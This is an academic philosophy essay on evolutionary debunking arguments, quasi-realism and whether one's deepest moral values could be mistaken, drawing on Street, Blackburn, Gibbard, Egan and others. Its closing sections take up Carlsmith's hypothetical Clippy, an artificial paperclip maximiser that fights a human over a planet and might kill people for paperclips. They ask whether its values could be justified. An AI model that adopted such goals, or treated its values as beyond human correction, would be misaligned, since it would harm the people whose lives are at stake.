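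Blackburn thinks that to find out whether evolution pushed us towards moral truth, we should look at particular moral truths and ask how evolution might have led us to appreciate them. He is sure that happiness is better than misery. He supposes that evolution or something else in his past made him think so, and he is grateful to it for pushing him towards a truth. He is also proud of being able to sympathise with other people, to be fair and to keep promises. This pride is itself one of his sentiments, but it doesn't extend to all of them, and most of us would say we also have tendencies we regret. So we can use this method to conclude that evolution influenced us badly in some ways. Blackburn also considers whether he might be wrong to value sympathy, which Nietzsche seems to have thought bad. He says he can worry about this for a while, but will probably end up thinking Nietzsche was odd,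 or monstrous, or only posing.

He also thinks Street misunderstands Neurath's boat. She writes of "ultimate" values that we might have got wrong at the start, but the point of the image is that any plank can be replaced. He adds that making our values more coherent is only one way to improve them.

Finally, Blackburn argues that if Street's argument worked, it would work against every moral theory. Anyone who thinks that a person can admire things that don't deserve it accepts that moral truth doesn't depend on what that person thinks. Christians think this about sinners, and Street thinks it about people who have not reflected enough. According to Blackburn, we would all have to choose one of three options:

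- deny that evolution or anything else contingent has shaped our moral judgments;
- say that a world in which we enjoy cruelty to animals would be just as good as this one, and that we have made no moral progress since the days of bear-baiting;
- be complete moral sceptics.

He hopes that nobody is happy with any of these.

### What Street can say in return

Street can probably avoid this choice. She denies only that moral truths are independent of *all* our attitudes, which leaves room for them to be independent of any particular one. She can say that it would be wrong to enjoy cruelty to animals even if we thought it was fine, because our other values condemn it. She can also condemn a world in which we had different values altogether, if she ties the word "wrong" to her actual values. But she has to accept that a person whose values all support cruelty, such as the ideally coherent Caligula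 she discusses, may be making no mistake.

She can also put her argument in terms of Ann's own judgments, so she doesn't need the mysterious object that Blackburn objects to. Ann thinks that kicking dogs is fine, and that it would be fine even if everyone thought otherwise. She also knows that if she had grown up where Ben did, she would have thought it was wrong. By her own standards, she would have been mistaken, and might have stayed mistaken no matter how carefully she reflected. So she believes that many people's histories have led them away from the truth, and it is fair to ask why she thinks hers didn't. She can answer that her culture taught her something true about dogs, but Ben can say the same about his.

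Blackburn will say that Ann should think about dogs instead of how she came to have her views. This is good advice, and following it might lead her to agree with Ben. But if she still disagrees with him, she will have to rely on her own standards again.

Blackburn does agree with Street about some realists. He thinks that if there are moral facts outside the natural world, and our moral opinions are attempts to describe them, then for all we know our opinions have nothing to do with the facts.

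### Gibbard's two kinds of realism

Gibbard's answer to Street appeared in the same 2011 volume as her paper, but he had already given a version of it in a lecture before her paper was published. Gibbard (2009), in *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, uses a real example of people with different standards. In the late 1940s his teacher Richard Brandt spent a year studying the ethics of some Hopi Indians. Young Hopi men had played a game in which they buried a chicken up to its neck and tried to pull it out as they rode past. When Brandt asked whether the chicken felt pain, they said it felt pain just as we do, but they saw nothing wrong with the game. Gibbard simplifies the story and supposes that "Brandt's Hopi" disagree with him only about whether the chicken's pain matters.

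He thinks the game is wrong, even for people who see nothing wrong with it. On his theory, this judgment is a plan to give weight to a chicken's pain, even for the case of being one of Brandt's Hopi. But he can't show that they are worse judges than he is without assuming that the pain matters. He compares this with consulting one of two qualified doctors who regard each other as fools and would give different diagnoses. Without other information, we have no reason to believe the doctor we happened to consult.

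Gibbard thinks this comparison is a serious problem for some realists but not for others. *Vast* realists think that moral facts are like any other facts, except that science can't discover them, and that our moral judgments indicate what they are. We then have to explain how we came to be good indicators of these facts, and Gibbard agrees with Street that we can't. *Tempered* realists also think that some moral facts are independent of us, but they don't insist on treating our judgments as indicators, and they deny that the basic moral facts could be completely unknowable to us. Gibbard's example is Ronald Dworkin, who thought that if we can't help believing something, steadily and wholeheartedly, we had better believe it. This may be good advice for someone deciding what is worth pursuing in life, though it would be bad advice for a detective with a hunch about a murder.

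Gibbard thinks quasi-realists should try to recover only what tempered realists say. He thinks they can also explain, as tempered realists can't, why we don't have to show that we can detect moral facts. This is puzzling if moral facts are as much facts as the shapes of everyday objects. Gibbard starts with planning, and treats moral judgments as restrictions on which plans and beliefs we may combine. For example, someone who thinks "Either it's not yet noon or I must leave now" rules out believing that it is noon while rejecting the plan to leave. We naturally ask whether a plan is wise, but it would be odd to ask how reliably it detects anything. So when Gibbard asks himself whether to hurt a chicken, he gives much more weight to what the pain is like than to the worry that he would have planned differently if he had been one of Brandt's Hopi.

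Critics may suspect that Gibbard has relaxed the requirements for moral knowledge just enough to escape Street's argument. He has a reason for relaxing them, since on his view moral judgments have a different function from beliefs about objects, but this reason may not be enough. Golub (2017), in *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge*, argues that expressivists can't avoid the question of why our moral judgments are generally true just by pointing out that these judgments are like desires. Quasi-realists also say that moral judgments are beliefs and that many are true, and those claims already raise the question.

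Sinclair and Chamberlain defend Golub by distinguishing between having an attitude and endorsing it. Quasi-realists can say that to think an attitude true is to endorse it. But a person can have attitudes she doesn't endorse, for instance because of her brain chemistry, so we can ask why the attitudes we have, or would have after careful thought, tend to be the ones that deserve endorsement. Sinclair and Chamberlain don't think it is enough to go through our beliefs one at a time, saying that murder is wrong because it ends lives and violence is wrong because it hurts. This explains why particular beliefs are true, but not why our way of forming beliefs tends to produce true ones.

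### Clara's love of joy

Street compares having the right values with winning a lottery. She thinks that assuming our history happened to lead us to the moral truth is as foolish as assuming we hold the winning ticket when we have no idea who won. On this view Clara should doubt her verdict on the paperclip universe. Natural selection gave her ancestors a liking for joy and a tendency to love their children, and would have done so even if neither joy nor love had been worth anything.

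*Moral Lottery* (2011), a blog post, objects that this comparison depends on the odds. In a lottery we know how the winner is chosen, so we know each ticket has the same small chance. We have no similar reason to think that all systems of values are equally likely to be correct.

If evolution would have made people value joy whether or not it was valuable, the fact that they value it is no evidence either way, and learning this should leave a person's confidence where it started. Suppose that Clara is 90 per cent confident that joy makes a universe better. After learning about evolution, she should still be 90 per cent confident. Suppose instead that she starts by thinking that exactly one of a thousand things is valuable, that joy is one of the thousand, and that each is equally likely to be the valuable one. She will then be 0.1 per cent confident, and learning about evolution won't change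 that either.

If Clara is confident partly because nearly everyone else values joy too, she should become less confident, since evolution explains why they agree. But her confidence probably rests mainly on what joy is like. Street can reply that joy seems good to Clara only because evolution made it seem so, and that if she sets aside everything evolution has influenced, she will have no reason to prefer joy to counting blades of grass. That may be true, but she will also have no reason to think the two are equally likely to be valuable. Starting from equal odds already means taking a view about joy, one that almost nobody holds.

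So evolution alone doesn't show that Clara is probably mistaken. Berker (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about metaethics in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* He grants that evolution has profoundly influenced our moral judgments, but argues that for the most part we can learn nothing from this about what ultimately makes anything right or good.

### Successors with another history

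Sinclair and Chamberlain think that quasi-realists can do more than refuse to be worried. They offer an explanation of why careful moral thinking is reliable, which Clara could apply to universes like this:

- How good a universe is depends on certain features of it, such as how much joy and love it contains.
- Careful and impartial reflection generally makes us aware of these features.
- When we are aware of them, we generally respond to them in the right way.

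If these claims are all true, our careful judgments about universes will also generally be true. The first is a moral claim, and Sinclair and Chamberlain admit that it might be false. The others are partly empirical and may also be false, for instance if impartial reflection makes it harder to understand what other people's lives are like. Sinclair and Chamberlain regard this possibility of error as an advantage, because no way of forming moral beliefs should be guaranteed to be reliable.

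But successors could have a history that made them care about paperclips. Perhaps somebody kept copying the machines that looked after paperclips best, until after many generations their descendants could reflect and argue about what is good. They could say that how good a universe is depends on how many paperclips it contains, that careful reflection makes them aware of the number, and that they respond to it in the right way. They could be grateful that their history made them love paperclips, as Blackburn is grateful that his made him prefer happiness. They might even be ashamed of ancestors who neglected paperclips for the sake of enjoyment.

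Clara will say that the successors' explanation fails at the first step, because paperclips don't make a universe good. A quasi-realist who shares her values will agree. But the successors will say the same about joy, and neither explanation will persuade anyone who doesn't already accept its first step. If the successors had instead inherited an inability to see logs, they would keep falling over them and could discover, by their own standards, that something was wrong with their eyes. Failing to value joy need not lead them to any similar discovery.

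This doesn't mean that Clara ought to trust them as much as she trusts herself. Gibbard's patient has no view about what is wrong with her, so when the doctors disagree she has no basis for deciding what to believe. Clara does have a view about joy, and if creatures with a different history would reject it, that is a reason to doubt it only if she thinks they are good judges of such things. Whether they are is partly a moral question, and she has moral reasons for thinking that they aren't. But she can't show, in a way that both sides could accept, that her history was a better guide than theirs.

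A robust realist can't do this either. Enoch's evolutionary explanation of why our beliefs match the moral facts assumes that survival is at least somewhat good, and the successors could give a parallel explanation that assumes the same of paperclips. The realist can add that at most one of these explanations is true, whoever gives it. That gives him a reason to hope that ours is true, but it doesn't help him find out.

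Timothy Williamson argues that another of Street's cases, about communities with different values, doesn't show that both communities fail to express mind-independent truths. Clarke-Doane accepts this in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, but thinks it leaves open what to do. Gibbard says that once he was convinced that no argument could make Brandt's Hopi care about hurting a chicken, he would try to change their minds by preaching to them, and would expect them to do the same to him. He would gladly discuss other questions with them, but he could no longer treat them as fellow inquirers into whether an animal's pain matters.

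## Someone who suspects that her deepest values are mistaken

Gibbard is sure enough that a chicken's pain matters to preach about it. Clara may be less sure of her values if the successors are harder to dismiss than beings who admire paperclips. Suppose they feel neither joy nor love, but have intense experiences of kinds no human has had and arrange their lives around them. Clara gives their universe hardly any points and calls it bad. Then she wonders whether she is only prejudiced against creatures so unlike herself.

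A robust realist can accept Clara's worry however far she takes it, because he thinks even her most careful judgment about these beings may be wrong. A quasi-realist has to explain what Clara is thinking when she suspects she is mistaken, without supposing that there is a fact her attitude fails to match.

Gamester (2022) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that deflationism about truth lets Clara call her own judgment true and people who disagree with it mistaken, but doesn't help her make sense of the possibility that she is mistaken herself.

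### Views that might not survive improvement

Blackburn offered an explanation of such doubts in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he knows that people who lack them form bad opinions. He says it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he never lacks them himself. So when he worries that one of his opinions is mistaken, he is worrying that he holds it because he lacks one of these qualities, and that he would give it up if he improved.

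This fits Clara's suspicion well. She has never had the successors' experiences and can barely imagine them, and she thinks people judge better when they have more imagination. If a more imaginative Clara would be moved by the successors' lives, her present verdict is a prejudice by her own standards.

The more imaginative Clara might in turn want to improve in ways that don't occur to Clara now. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, imagines a great hall of possible observers, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. He most admires an observer called Irene, but she may admire someone else, and he thinks he had better trust her about that. The series may end with Edna, who would not approve of any change to her own position. If it instead goes on for ever or runs in a circle, he would look for a point after which no observer changes their mind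 about the question.

### Egan's objection

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, grants that an account like Blackburn's explains many of our worries about being wrong, but argues that it fails for fundamental error. He calls a belief stable if no change the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to give it up. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, points out that this doesn't settle when she has to endorse the changes. She might endorse them all now, approve of them all in retrospect, or endorse each one as it happens. Ridge chooses the last reading, because someone whose belief is stable in this sense has no rational way to abandon it.

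Egan's argument then runs as follows, with Clara in the place of "I":

1. On Blackburn's account, Clara's belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to give it up.
2. If her belief is stable, no improvement would lead her to give it up.
3. So none of her beliefs can be both stable and mistaken, and she can know this a priori, without examining any of them.
4. Other people can have beliefs that are both stable and mistaken.
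5. So there is a kind of moral error that other people can make and that Clara knows she can't.

The fourth step rests on cases like Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. He is never muddled, and he would never welcome a change that made him kinder. His belief that he should torture people is therefore stable, but Clara will say that it is false. She uses his standards to decide whether his belief is stable and her own to decide whether it is mistaken. She judges her own beliefs by her own standards on both questions, which is why she can't judge one of them to be both stable and mistaken.

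Egan thinks this is smug in just the way that Blackburn wanted to avoid. We ordinarily assume that nobody has a guarantee against a kind of moral error that everyone else can make. Bex-Priestley points out that this assumption is itself evaluative, so expressivism doesn't commit anyone to it. But quasi-realists have promised to make sense of what we ordinarily think, so they have to let Clara hold this assumption without contradicting herself. Ridge adds that the guarantee looks barely coherent, given that every other quasi-realist will claim it too. Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon have endorsed versions of Egan's objection.

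### Blackburn's reply and what it leaves out

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that the believer would *regard* as improvements. He accepts that a view is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but denies that it is true if nothing he could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. On this reply, Clara can say that her condemnation of the successors may be stable and still wrong, because she may fail to recognise an improvement that would undermine it.

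Ridge agrees that Egan made this slip, but doesn't think that pointing it out is enough. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, gives one reason to be dissatisfied. Blackburn can be confident that a view which survives every real improvement is true, because he counts replacing a false belief with a true one as an improvement. But then, when Clara says that she might be mistaken, she is saying that her view might not survive a process that includes correcting mistakes. This doesn't explain what she means by a mistake.

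In 2015, Sebastian Köhler made the related complaint that Blackburn doesn't say which state of mind Clara expresses with "My view is stable, but it might be mistaken." On the obvious interpretation, she approves of certain changes and believes that her view might not survive them. But she also believes that her view would survive every change she considers an improvement, and those are the changes she approves of. Köhler concluded that her state of mind is inconsistent and that Egan's objection therefore stands.

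### Would not and could not

Ridge thinks that the state Köhler describes is consistent. He is extremely confident that if he drops his pen, it will fall to the floor. But he hasn't completely ruled out that a fairy will hold it up, so he can also say that he might drop it and it might not fall. His belief about what *would* happen concerns possibilities close to the actual world, while his remark about what *might* happen covers everything he hasn't completely excluded. Similarly, Ridge is confident that pleasure is sometimes good as an end and that no further reflection would change his mind. He still gives a nonzero probability to meeting a moral saint whose testimony would lead him, by his own standards, to give up the belief. Clara can have both attitudes about joy.

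Egan could define stability more strictly, so that a belief is stable only if no course of improvement *could* overturn it. Ridge admits that a person who is certain that her belief is stable in this sense can't consistently add that she might be mistaken. But he thinks nobody should be so certain about a substantive moral belief, since Stoics, ascetics and some followers of Kant have denied that pleasure is good, and intelligent philosophers have argued that nothing is good. Expressivism would then make someone smug only if she was already far too certain of her belief.

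Bex-Priestley replies that this runs together two vices. Someone may be too certain that she will never change her mind, which he calls misplaced certainty, without thinking that she has a protection against error that nobody else has. And the objection doesn't need anyone to be certain. Clara can admit that she doesn't know whether her verdict on the successors is stable in the stronger sense, and then ask what would follow if it were. According to Bex-Priestley, an expressivist has to accept what he calls the Anti-Realist Conditional:

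> Necessarily, if my judgement J is stable, then it is true.

To deny this, Clara would have to think it possible that her judgment is both stable and false. On Blackburn's account of error, she would then have to think that a process she approves of might overturn a judgment that no such process could overturn. That is inconsistent, so however unsure she is that any of her judgments is stable, she has to accept the conditional, which no realist would accept.

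### Accepting the guarantee

Bex-Priestley concludes that Egan was right about what expressivism implies, and that quasi-realism in Blackburn's sense fails because realists can make some moral claims that expressivists can't. But he remains an expressivist and thinks he has lost nothing worth having.

Bex-Priestley sees three ways to live with the result. An expressivist might hope that everybody's reflection would eventually lead to the same conclusions, so that even Caligula would come to approve of changes that made him give up cruelty. She might say that Caligula's judgments are true relative to the end of his own inquiry. Or she might accept that other people can be cut off from the truth in a way that she can't be. Bex-Priestley chooses the third, because he can't bring himself to say that Caligula speaks the truth.

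This sounds arrogant, but he thinks it changes little in practice. He can doubt any of his moral opinions, even those that matter most to him. He can think that many people are better at moral inquiry than he is and try to learn from them. He can't believe both that some of his opinions are false and that nothing he would accept as an improvement could correct them, but he doubts that ordinary people ever had this thought, since they don't think about what they can know a priori. As far as he knows, he has never met anybody in Caligula's position. He adds that he has to check this for each other person and for his own past and future selves, but that his present self has the guarantee without checking. In *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), Lenman also argues that Egan's worry becomes more manageable once we consider what sort of vice smugness is.

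Bex-Priestley even counts the guarantee as an advantage. A realist who meets Caligula has to explain why his moral faculties are faulty and hers are not. An expressivist can say that she trusts her own because she can't coherently do otherwise, which would also answer Street's suggestion that we are probably hopeless at recognising moral truth. Bex-Priestley denies that this makes the truth depend on her. On his view, she is a decent judge because she has certain qualities Caligula lacks, and which qualities those are is a moral question like any other.

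This guarantee is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Schroeder's example of the round earth illustrates, a thought that a person can't coherently have about herself may still be true. If Caligula is an expressivist, he can't coherently believe that his cruelty is a stable mistake either, but Bex-Priestley thinks that it is one. The guarantee limits how Clara can coherently think of herself, but it isn't evidence that she is any good at judging universes. That evidence has to come from her moral views about what makes a good judge, so she is in the same position as she was after Blackburn's reply to Street.

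### Doubt as lack of confidence

Bex-Priestley's result depends on understanding "I might be mistaken" as a thought about what would happen if one improved. Beddor rejects that assumption, taking up an objection of Schroeder's. If the assumption is right, "The successors' universe might not be bad" means the same as "I might not disapprove of their universe if I were an idealised judge." But expressivists insist that "Their universe is not bad" does not mean the same as "I would not disapprove of it if I were an idealised judge", because the second sentence reports what the speaker's attitude would be. It is hard to see why adding "might" to both should make them equivalent.

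Beddor begins instead with sentences like "It might be raining". Many philosophers think that a person who says this is expressing some confidence, perhaps very little, that it is raining, rather than describing anything. Likewise, someone who says "I believe their universe is bad, but I might be mistaken" reports her belief and expresses some confidence that the universe isn't bad. This is consistent, because we can believe things without being certain of them.

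Clara can now have the thought that gave Blackburn trouble. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that she is 80 per cent confident that her condemnation of the successors would survive every improvement. If it would, she is 95 per cent confident that it is correct, and if it wouldn't, she is 40 per cent confident. Overall she is then 84 per cent confident that the universe is bad, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84. Her remaining 16 per cent of doubt has two parts:

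| Possibility | Clara's confidence |
|---|---|
| Her view is mistaken, and improvement would overturn it | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent |
| Her view is mistaken, and no improvement would overturn it | 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 per cent |

Blackburn's account explains the 12 per cent. If the Anti-Realist Conditional is true, the 4 per cent has to be zero. On Beddor's account it needn't be, and Clara has no special protection from error. She would be incoherent if she said that she was rationally *certain* the universe was bad but might be mistaken, though Beddor thinks this sounds odd anyway.

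If moral judgments are attitudes, an expressivist still has to say what it is to be 95 per cent confident of a moral claim. Being more confident can't be disapproving more strongly because, as Michael Smith argued in 2002, a person may be fairly sure that something is slightly wrong, or half suspect that it is terribly wrong. Beddor therefore uses two measures, following a suggestion of Sepielli's. On this account, someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong plans to have reactions such as blame towards people who eat it. The severity of the blame she plans reflects how wrong she thinks it is, and the degree to which she plans to blame them reflects how confident she is. For a universe that is nobody's fault, regret might take the place of blame. Expressivists also need to explain why degrees of planning should obey the laws of probability, as the sums about Clara assume. Ridge, whose own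 reply depends on moral probabilities, acknowledges that he is assuming some such theory will work.

If one does, Clara can suspect that her values are fundamentally mistaken, though she may not have a reason to. A realist has a reason, since he thinks the facts are independent of her. The mistakes Clara has found in her own values don't give her one, because she was able to find them. But she has seen other people hold on to bad values that no argument could change, and she has no evidence that she is different from them. This is an ordinary reason for humility, and a quasi-realist can accept it.

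### Questions that no inquiry would settle

Gamester stays closer to Blackburn. He thinks that expressivists need to explain what it is for a moral judgment to be correct, and that calling this just another moral question doesn't explain it. We were puzzled about how attitudes can be correct at all, and learning that the answer will express a further attitude leaves him "just a bit dizzier".

Gamester starts from the idea that people who think about a moral question are trying to improve their outlook by their own lights. An outlook is *accessible* to Clara if she could reach it by a series of changes, each an improvement by the lights of the outlook she had just before it. Her outlook is a stable point for the judgment that the successors' universe is bad if she makes that judgment and so does every outlook accessible to her. It is a stable point for not making the judgment if neither she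 nor any accessible outlook makes it. It is an unstable point if, however much she improves, some further improvement will change her mind again. Gamester bases his account of correctness on these outcomes.

To answer the charge of smugness, Gamester says that it can be indeterminate who is right when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally. If Clara's outlook is a stable point for condemning the successors' universe and another reasonable outlook is a stable point for admiring it, she need not say that people with the other outlook are making a mistake to which she is immune. In *Expressivism and moral vagueness* (2025), he explains this kind of indeterminacy as resistance to inquiry.

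This removes the smugness, but only where Clara counts the other outlook as reasonable. She presumably doesn't count Caligula's as reasonable, and would still say that he is wrong. A realist will complain that Gamester has left out the possibility he cares about, which is that when two reasonable people can't settle their disagreement, one of them may simply be right.

### The thought that nothing matters

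Clara might doubt more than her verdict on the successors. She might suspect that joy and love don't matter either, and that no future would be better or worse than any other.

R. M. Hare told a story about a Swiss student who became convinced that nothing matters. Hare suggested to him that we use the word "matters" to express concern, and pointed out that the student was concerned about many things. On this diagnosis, the student had misunderstood the word. Expressivists may find the diagnosis attractive, because if "Nothing matters" expresses indifference to everything, somebody who cares about his friends can't sincerely say it.

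But Clara does care about joy, and she wonders whether it deserves her concern. On Blackburn's account, she is wondering whether she would care about nothing if she improved. This is puzzling, because someone who cared about nothing wouldn't think that any change had been an improvement. Ridge's distinction helps here. A series of improvements could end in complete indifference if Clara only has to endorse each change as it happens, but not if she has to endorse the changes afterwards. For example, she might value honesty with herself, examine the things she cares about one after another, and decide each time that she had only been sentimental, until finally she gave up caring about honesty too.

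An expressivist who accepts the Anti-Realist Conditional would then have to say that if Clara's reflection permanently left her caring about nothing, nothing would matter. Most people would sooner conclude that something had gone wrong with her reflection. Clara can say this too if she counts as improvements only changes that leave her able to care about something, but that rules out nihilism in advance.

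On Beddor's account, she can have a little confidence that nothing matters. Ridge thinks everyone should, because careful moral thinking might conceivably lead to that conclusion, and because expressivism might be false and a view like Mackie's true, in which case nothing is good. The second reason doesn't apply to an expressivist who is sure of her theory, since she already agrees with Mackie that there are no independent moral facts and doesn't regard this as a reason to stop caring.

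### How much Clara can concede to the successors

Most of Clara's worry about prejudice makes sense on any of these accounts. She can try to find out what the successors' experiences are like, ask whether she would dismiss the same experiences in human beings, and change her verdict if she was wrong. If she can't find out because no human mind could have those experiences, she can reasonably be less confident in her verdict. She can do all this without settling whether there are independent moral facts.

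She can also call the successors fundamentally mistaken, meaning that no change they would welcome could lead them to see what is wrong with their universe. Bex-Priestley would only require her to examine them first, since they may be people with whom she can have a useful argument. If she finds that they are cut off from the truth as she sees it, she has to believe that she isn't, while they may believe the reverse. On Gamester's view she also has to ask whether their outlook is reasonable, and if it is, she should stop calling them mistaken. She may well decide that beings who live for strange experiences are reasonable and that beings who live for paperclips aren't.

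The 4 per cent of doubt that Blackburn's account leaves out could still affect what Clara does. Further reflection wouldn't remove it, since by hypothesis it would leave her view unchanged. But if she could decide the whole future by her own values, even a small chance of being incurably wrong would be a reason to leave room for others. Someone who accepts the Anti-Realist Conditional can also want to leave room, out of respect for the successors or because she hasn't finished reflecting. But once she was sure that no improvement could change her mind, she couldn't give her own possible error as a reason.

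## A human and a paperclip maximiser fight over an empty planet

Clara's willingness to leave room for others won't settle much if the others want everything, or if she decides that paperclips deserve no room at all. Carlsmith describes such a conflict between Clippy, an artificial agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and a person, whom we can take to be Clara. Clippy's psychology is rich enough for us to say that it cares about paperclips and sees them as things to be made. It would still care about them after ideal reflection, even if it understood every fact that isn't about value. Clara's love of joy and understanding would also survive ideal reflection. They come across an empty planet, which Clara wants to flourish and Clippy wants to turn into paperclips. Neither will divide it, trade or compromise, so they fight.

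Carlsmith uses the case to examine theories on which value ultimately depends on what an agent cares about. He thinks that on such a theory, the fight looks the same from an impartial perspective as one between Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, and Staply, a staple maximiser. Both sides are trying to make the world they want, and neither goal is better from that perspective.

Clara can improve her position by fixing "good" to the values she actually has, as some theories of the paperclip universe allow. But Clippy can do this too:

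| Clara | Clippy |
|---|---|
| Joy is good. | Paperclips are good. |
| Joy would be good even if I loved paperclips. | Paperclips would be good even if I loved joy. |
| Clippy's values are mistaken. | Clara's values are mistaken. |

Carlsmith's symmetry point is that whatever a theory of the word "good" does for Clara, the same theory applied to Clippy's matching word does for Clippy. If we haven't already taken a side, the theory gives us no reason to take hers.

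### What the two of them disagree about

Carlsmith uses "subjectivism" for a wide range of theories, including some that their defenders call realist. Expressivists can at least say that Clara and Clippy disagree and aren't just reporting their tastes, as they say about Fred and Susan's disagreement over lying.

The emotivist Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. In his example, two people plan to dine together, and one suggests a restaurant with music but the other doesn't want to hear any. They may agree about what every restaurant in town is like, but they can't both have their way. According to Stevenson, people disagree in attitude when they have opposed attitudes to the same thing and at least one of them has a motive for changing or challenging the other's attitude. Clara and Clippy fit this description. They agree about how many paperclips the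 planet would yield and how many people could live there, but they have opposed attitudes about what to do with it.

But a conflict of desires isn't always a moral disagreement. Kant tells a joke about Francis I, who said that he and his brother Charles wanted the same thing, Milan. The two kings have opposed attitudes to Charles getting Milan, yet each might think that any king should take whatever cities he can.

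Gibbard's theory distinguishes the two cases because it lets a person plan for being somebody else, as in his discussion of the Hopi game. Francis plans to take Milan for Francis if he is Francis, and for Charles if he is Charles. Charles has the same plans, so they agree about what to do even though they fight. Clara plans to make the planet flourish whether she is Clara or Clippy, while Clippy plans to make paperclips in either position. They therefore disagree about what to do in both positions.

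Why call this a disagreement and not just a difference? Gibbard's answer starts from a single person. If Clara decides on Monday to spare the planet and on Tuesday to mine it, she rejects her earlier decision, which is more than being in a different state of mind. She couldn't make up her mind over time unless she could accept or reject her earlier plans. We can treat other people's plans in the same way, and we have a reason to do so when we are working out together how to live. This reason is much weaker for Clara and Clippy, who aren't working anything out together.

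One reader suggested to Carlsmith that moral discussion with Clippy is pointless because Clippy endorses no moral theory. Carlsmith replied that we can easily imagine a Clippy that moralises about paperclips and demands that everyone make them. The reader thought we might then be able to reason with it, for instance by asking whether it would like to be in pain. This might work on an agent that dislikes pain and wants its principles to apply to everyone alike, but it won't work on one that would gladly suffer for more paperclips, as some people would for their religion.

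An expressivist can say that the fight over the planet involves a real disagreement, which wouldn't follow if moral claims only reported the speakers' tastes. But Clippy and Staply disagree in the same way, so this kind of disagreement doesn't set the human apart from Clippy.

### Clippy's obligations

A more troubling consequence would be that Clippy does nothing wrong. Samuel Kerstein, who defends a Kantian view, argued that on Blackburn's theory a person's obligations are based on her feelings. Someone who feels no sympathy for a minority would then have no obligation not to abuse its members. If this is right, an agent that has never felt anything for human beings has no obligation not to turn them into paperclips.

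Blackburn was shocked that anyone could take him to mean this. He thinks Kerstein confuses two projects that Hume described as the work of an anatomist and of a painter. The anatomist explains which states of mind people express when they moralise, and this explanation involves feelings. The painter says where our obligations come from, and will hardly ever mention the feelings of the person who is obliged. Parents have obligations to their young children because the children are dependent and nobody else will meet their needs. A parent who stops caring still has these obligations, just as someone who stops caring about a debt still owes the money.

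Blackburn lists some conditionals that are easy to confuse:

- If we had not had these feelings, we would not have condemned parents who neglect their children.
- If we had not had these feelings, we would have neglected our own children, or laughed at the obligation.
- If some parents don't have these feelings, they are likely to neglect their children.
- If some parents don't have these feelings, they have no obligation to their children.

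He accepts the first three as harmless and rejects the last, which he calls "false and deadly". He blames the confusion on phrases like "is based on" and "stems from", which can introduce either the anatomist's explanation or the painter's. He points out that Kerstein's argument, if it worked, would refute every theory that explains our moral capacities by something that varies between people, such as language, culture or upbringing.

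Blackburn allows that some obligations depend on what people think. In some communities returning a gift might be insulting, and so it would be wrong there. He calls these etiquette cases. The dispute over the planet isn't one of them, since the people who could live there would lose their lives and happiness whatever the local custom was.

Clara can therefore say that Clippy ought not to take the planet, and that its indifference to joy is no excuse. She might hesitate to call Clippy's behaviour *wrong*, because Clippy may, as Carlsmith concedes, be too alien for our usual judgments of right and wrong. But she can call the result bad without blaming anyone, as we do when a flood destroys a village.

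Blackburn's reply to Christopher Peacocke is also relevant to the table above. Peacocke introduced a notation that records both the people whose attitudes we judge by and the world they are judging. He argued that, for a quasi-realist, "Inflicting avoidable pain is wrong" must be false when we judge by the attitudes of people who are happy to inflict it. Blackburn replies that an entry of this kind only describes what those people think. We may say that the Iraq war was justified from George Bush's point of view, meaning that Bush thought it was justified. It doesn't follow that the war was justified in one place and unjustified in another.

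In the same way, "A planet of paperclips is good from Clippy's standpoint" is true only as a description of Clippy. The table's two columns describe matching attitudes, and someone who infers from this that neither side is right is adding her own verdict. Blackburn contrasts disagreements about values with differences in taste. The chemical phenol-thio-urea tastes bitter to some people and bland to others, and once we know this we lose any strong conviction that our tongues are right and theirs are wrong. He thinks people with brutal values are depraved and bad judges of value, not "just" different.

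A quasi-realist can also question what Carlsmith means by an impartial perspective. If being impartial means giving equal weight to everyone who stands to gain or lose, Clara's fight with Clippy is very different from Clippy's fight with Staply, because only the first puts at stake the lives of everyone who might flourish on the planet. The two fights look alike only to somebody who has stopped caring about anyone, and we have no reason to think that this person sees more clearly.

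This seems right, but it doesn't remove the symmetry. Clippy could say that Clara is obliged to make paperclips even if she doesn't feel obliged, and that the two fights look alike only to somebody who has stopped caring about paperclips. Blackburn would expect this. He thinks the wish to refute wicked people by standards they have to accept is a noble dream, and he would rather not let good behaviour depend on its coming true. He suggests educating people's passions so that the best ones are the strongest.

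### Caligula's reasons

The ideally coherent Caligula is a human version of Clippy. According to Street's Humean constructivism, a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own values, so Caligula can have a reason to torture people for fun.

Constructivists influenced by Kant disagree with Street about whether such a person is possible. Christine Korsgaard thinks that some moral judgments follow from every possible practical point of view. If she is right, both Caligula and Clippy are incoherent. Realists agree with Street that Caligula is possible but say he acts wrongly. Dworkin thought that only realism can support our conviction that torture is always wrong, and he regarded this as a strong reason to be a realist even if realists have no answer to Street's argument from evolution.

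Dworkin overlooks the quasi-realists here. Gibbard can plan not to torture anyone even in the case of being Caligula, and on his theory, to plan this is to think that Caligula ought not to torture anyone. Clara can likewise deny that Clippy ought to make paperclips. Carlsmith thinks a central objection to many anti-realist views is that they imply that an ideally coherent paperclip maximiser ought to maximise paperclips, even if this means killing somebody. Expressivists don't have to accept this, which is their clearest advantage over Street.

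Street can answer that the implication is less repugnant than it sounds. If Caligula's values really are fully coherent, he is quite unlike any human tyrant, who would have wanted friends, or admiration, or to be thought just. The rest of us still have excellent reasons, based on our own values, to stop him. Clara would fight Clippy just as hard if she accepted Street's view.

But Clara would have to describe her opposition to Clippy differently. If she accepts Street's view, she thinks Clippy is doing what it has most reason to do, and she opposes it because she has reasons of her own. A quasi-realist Clara thinks Clippy has no good reason to cover the planet with paperclips. When she calls it mistaken, she means that it cares about the wrong thing, since it has not overlooked a fact or reasoned badly.

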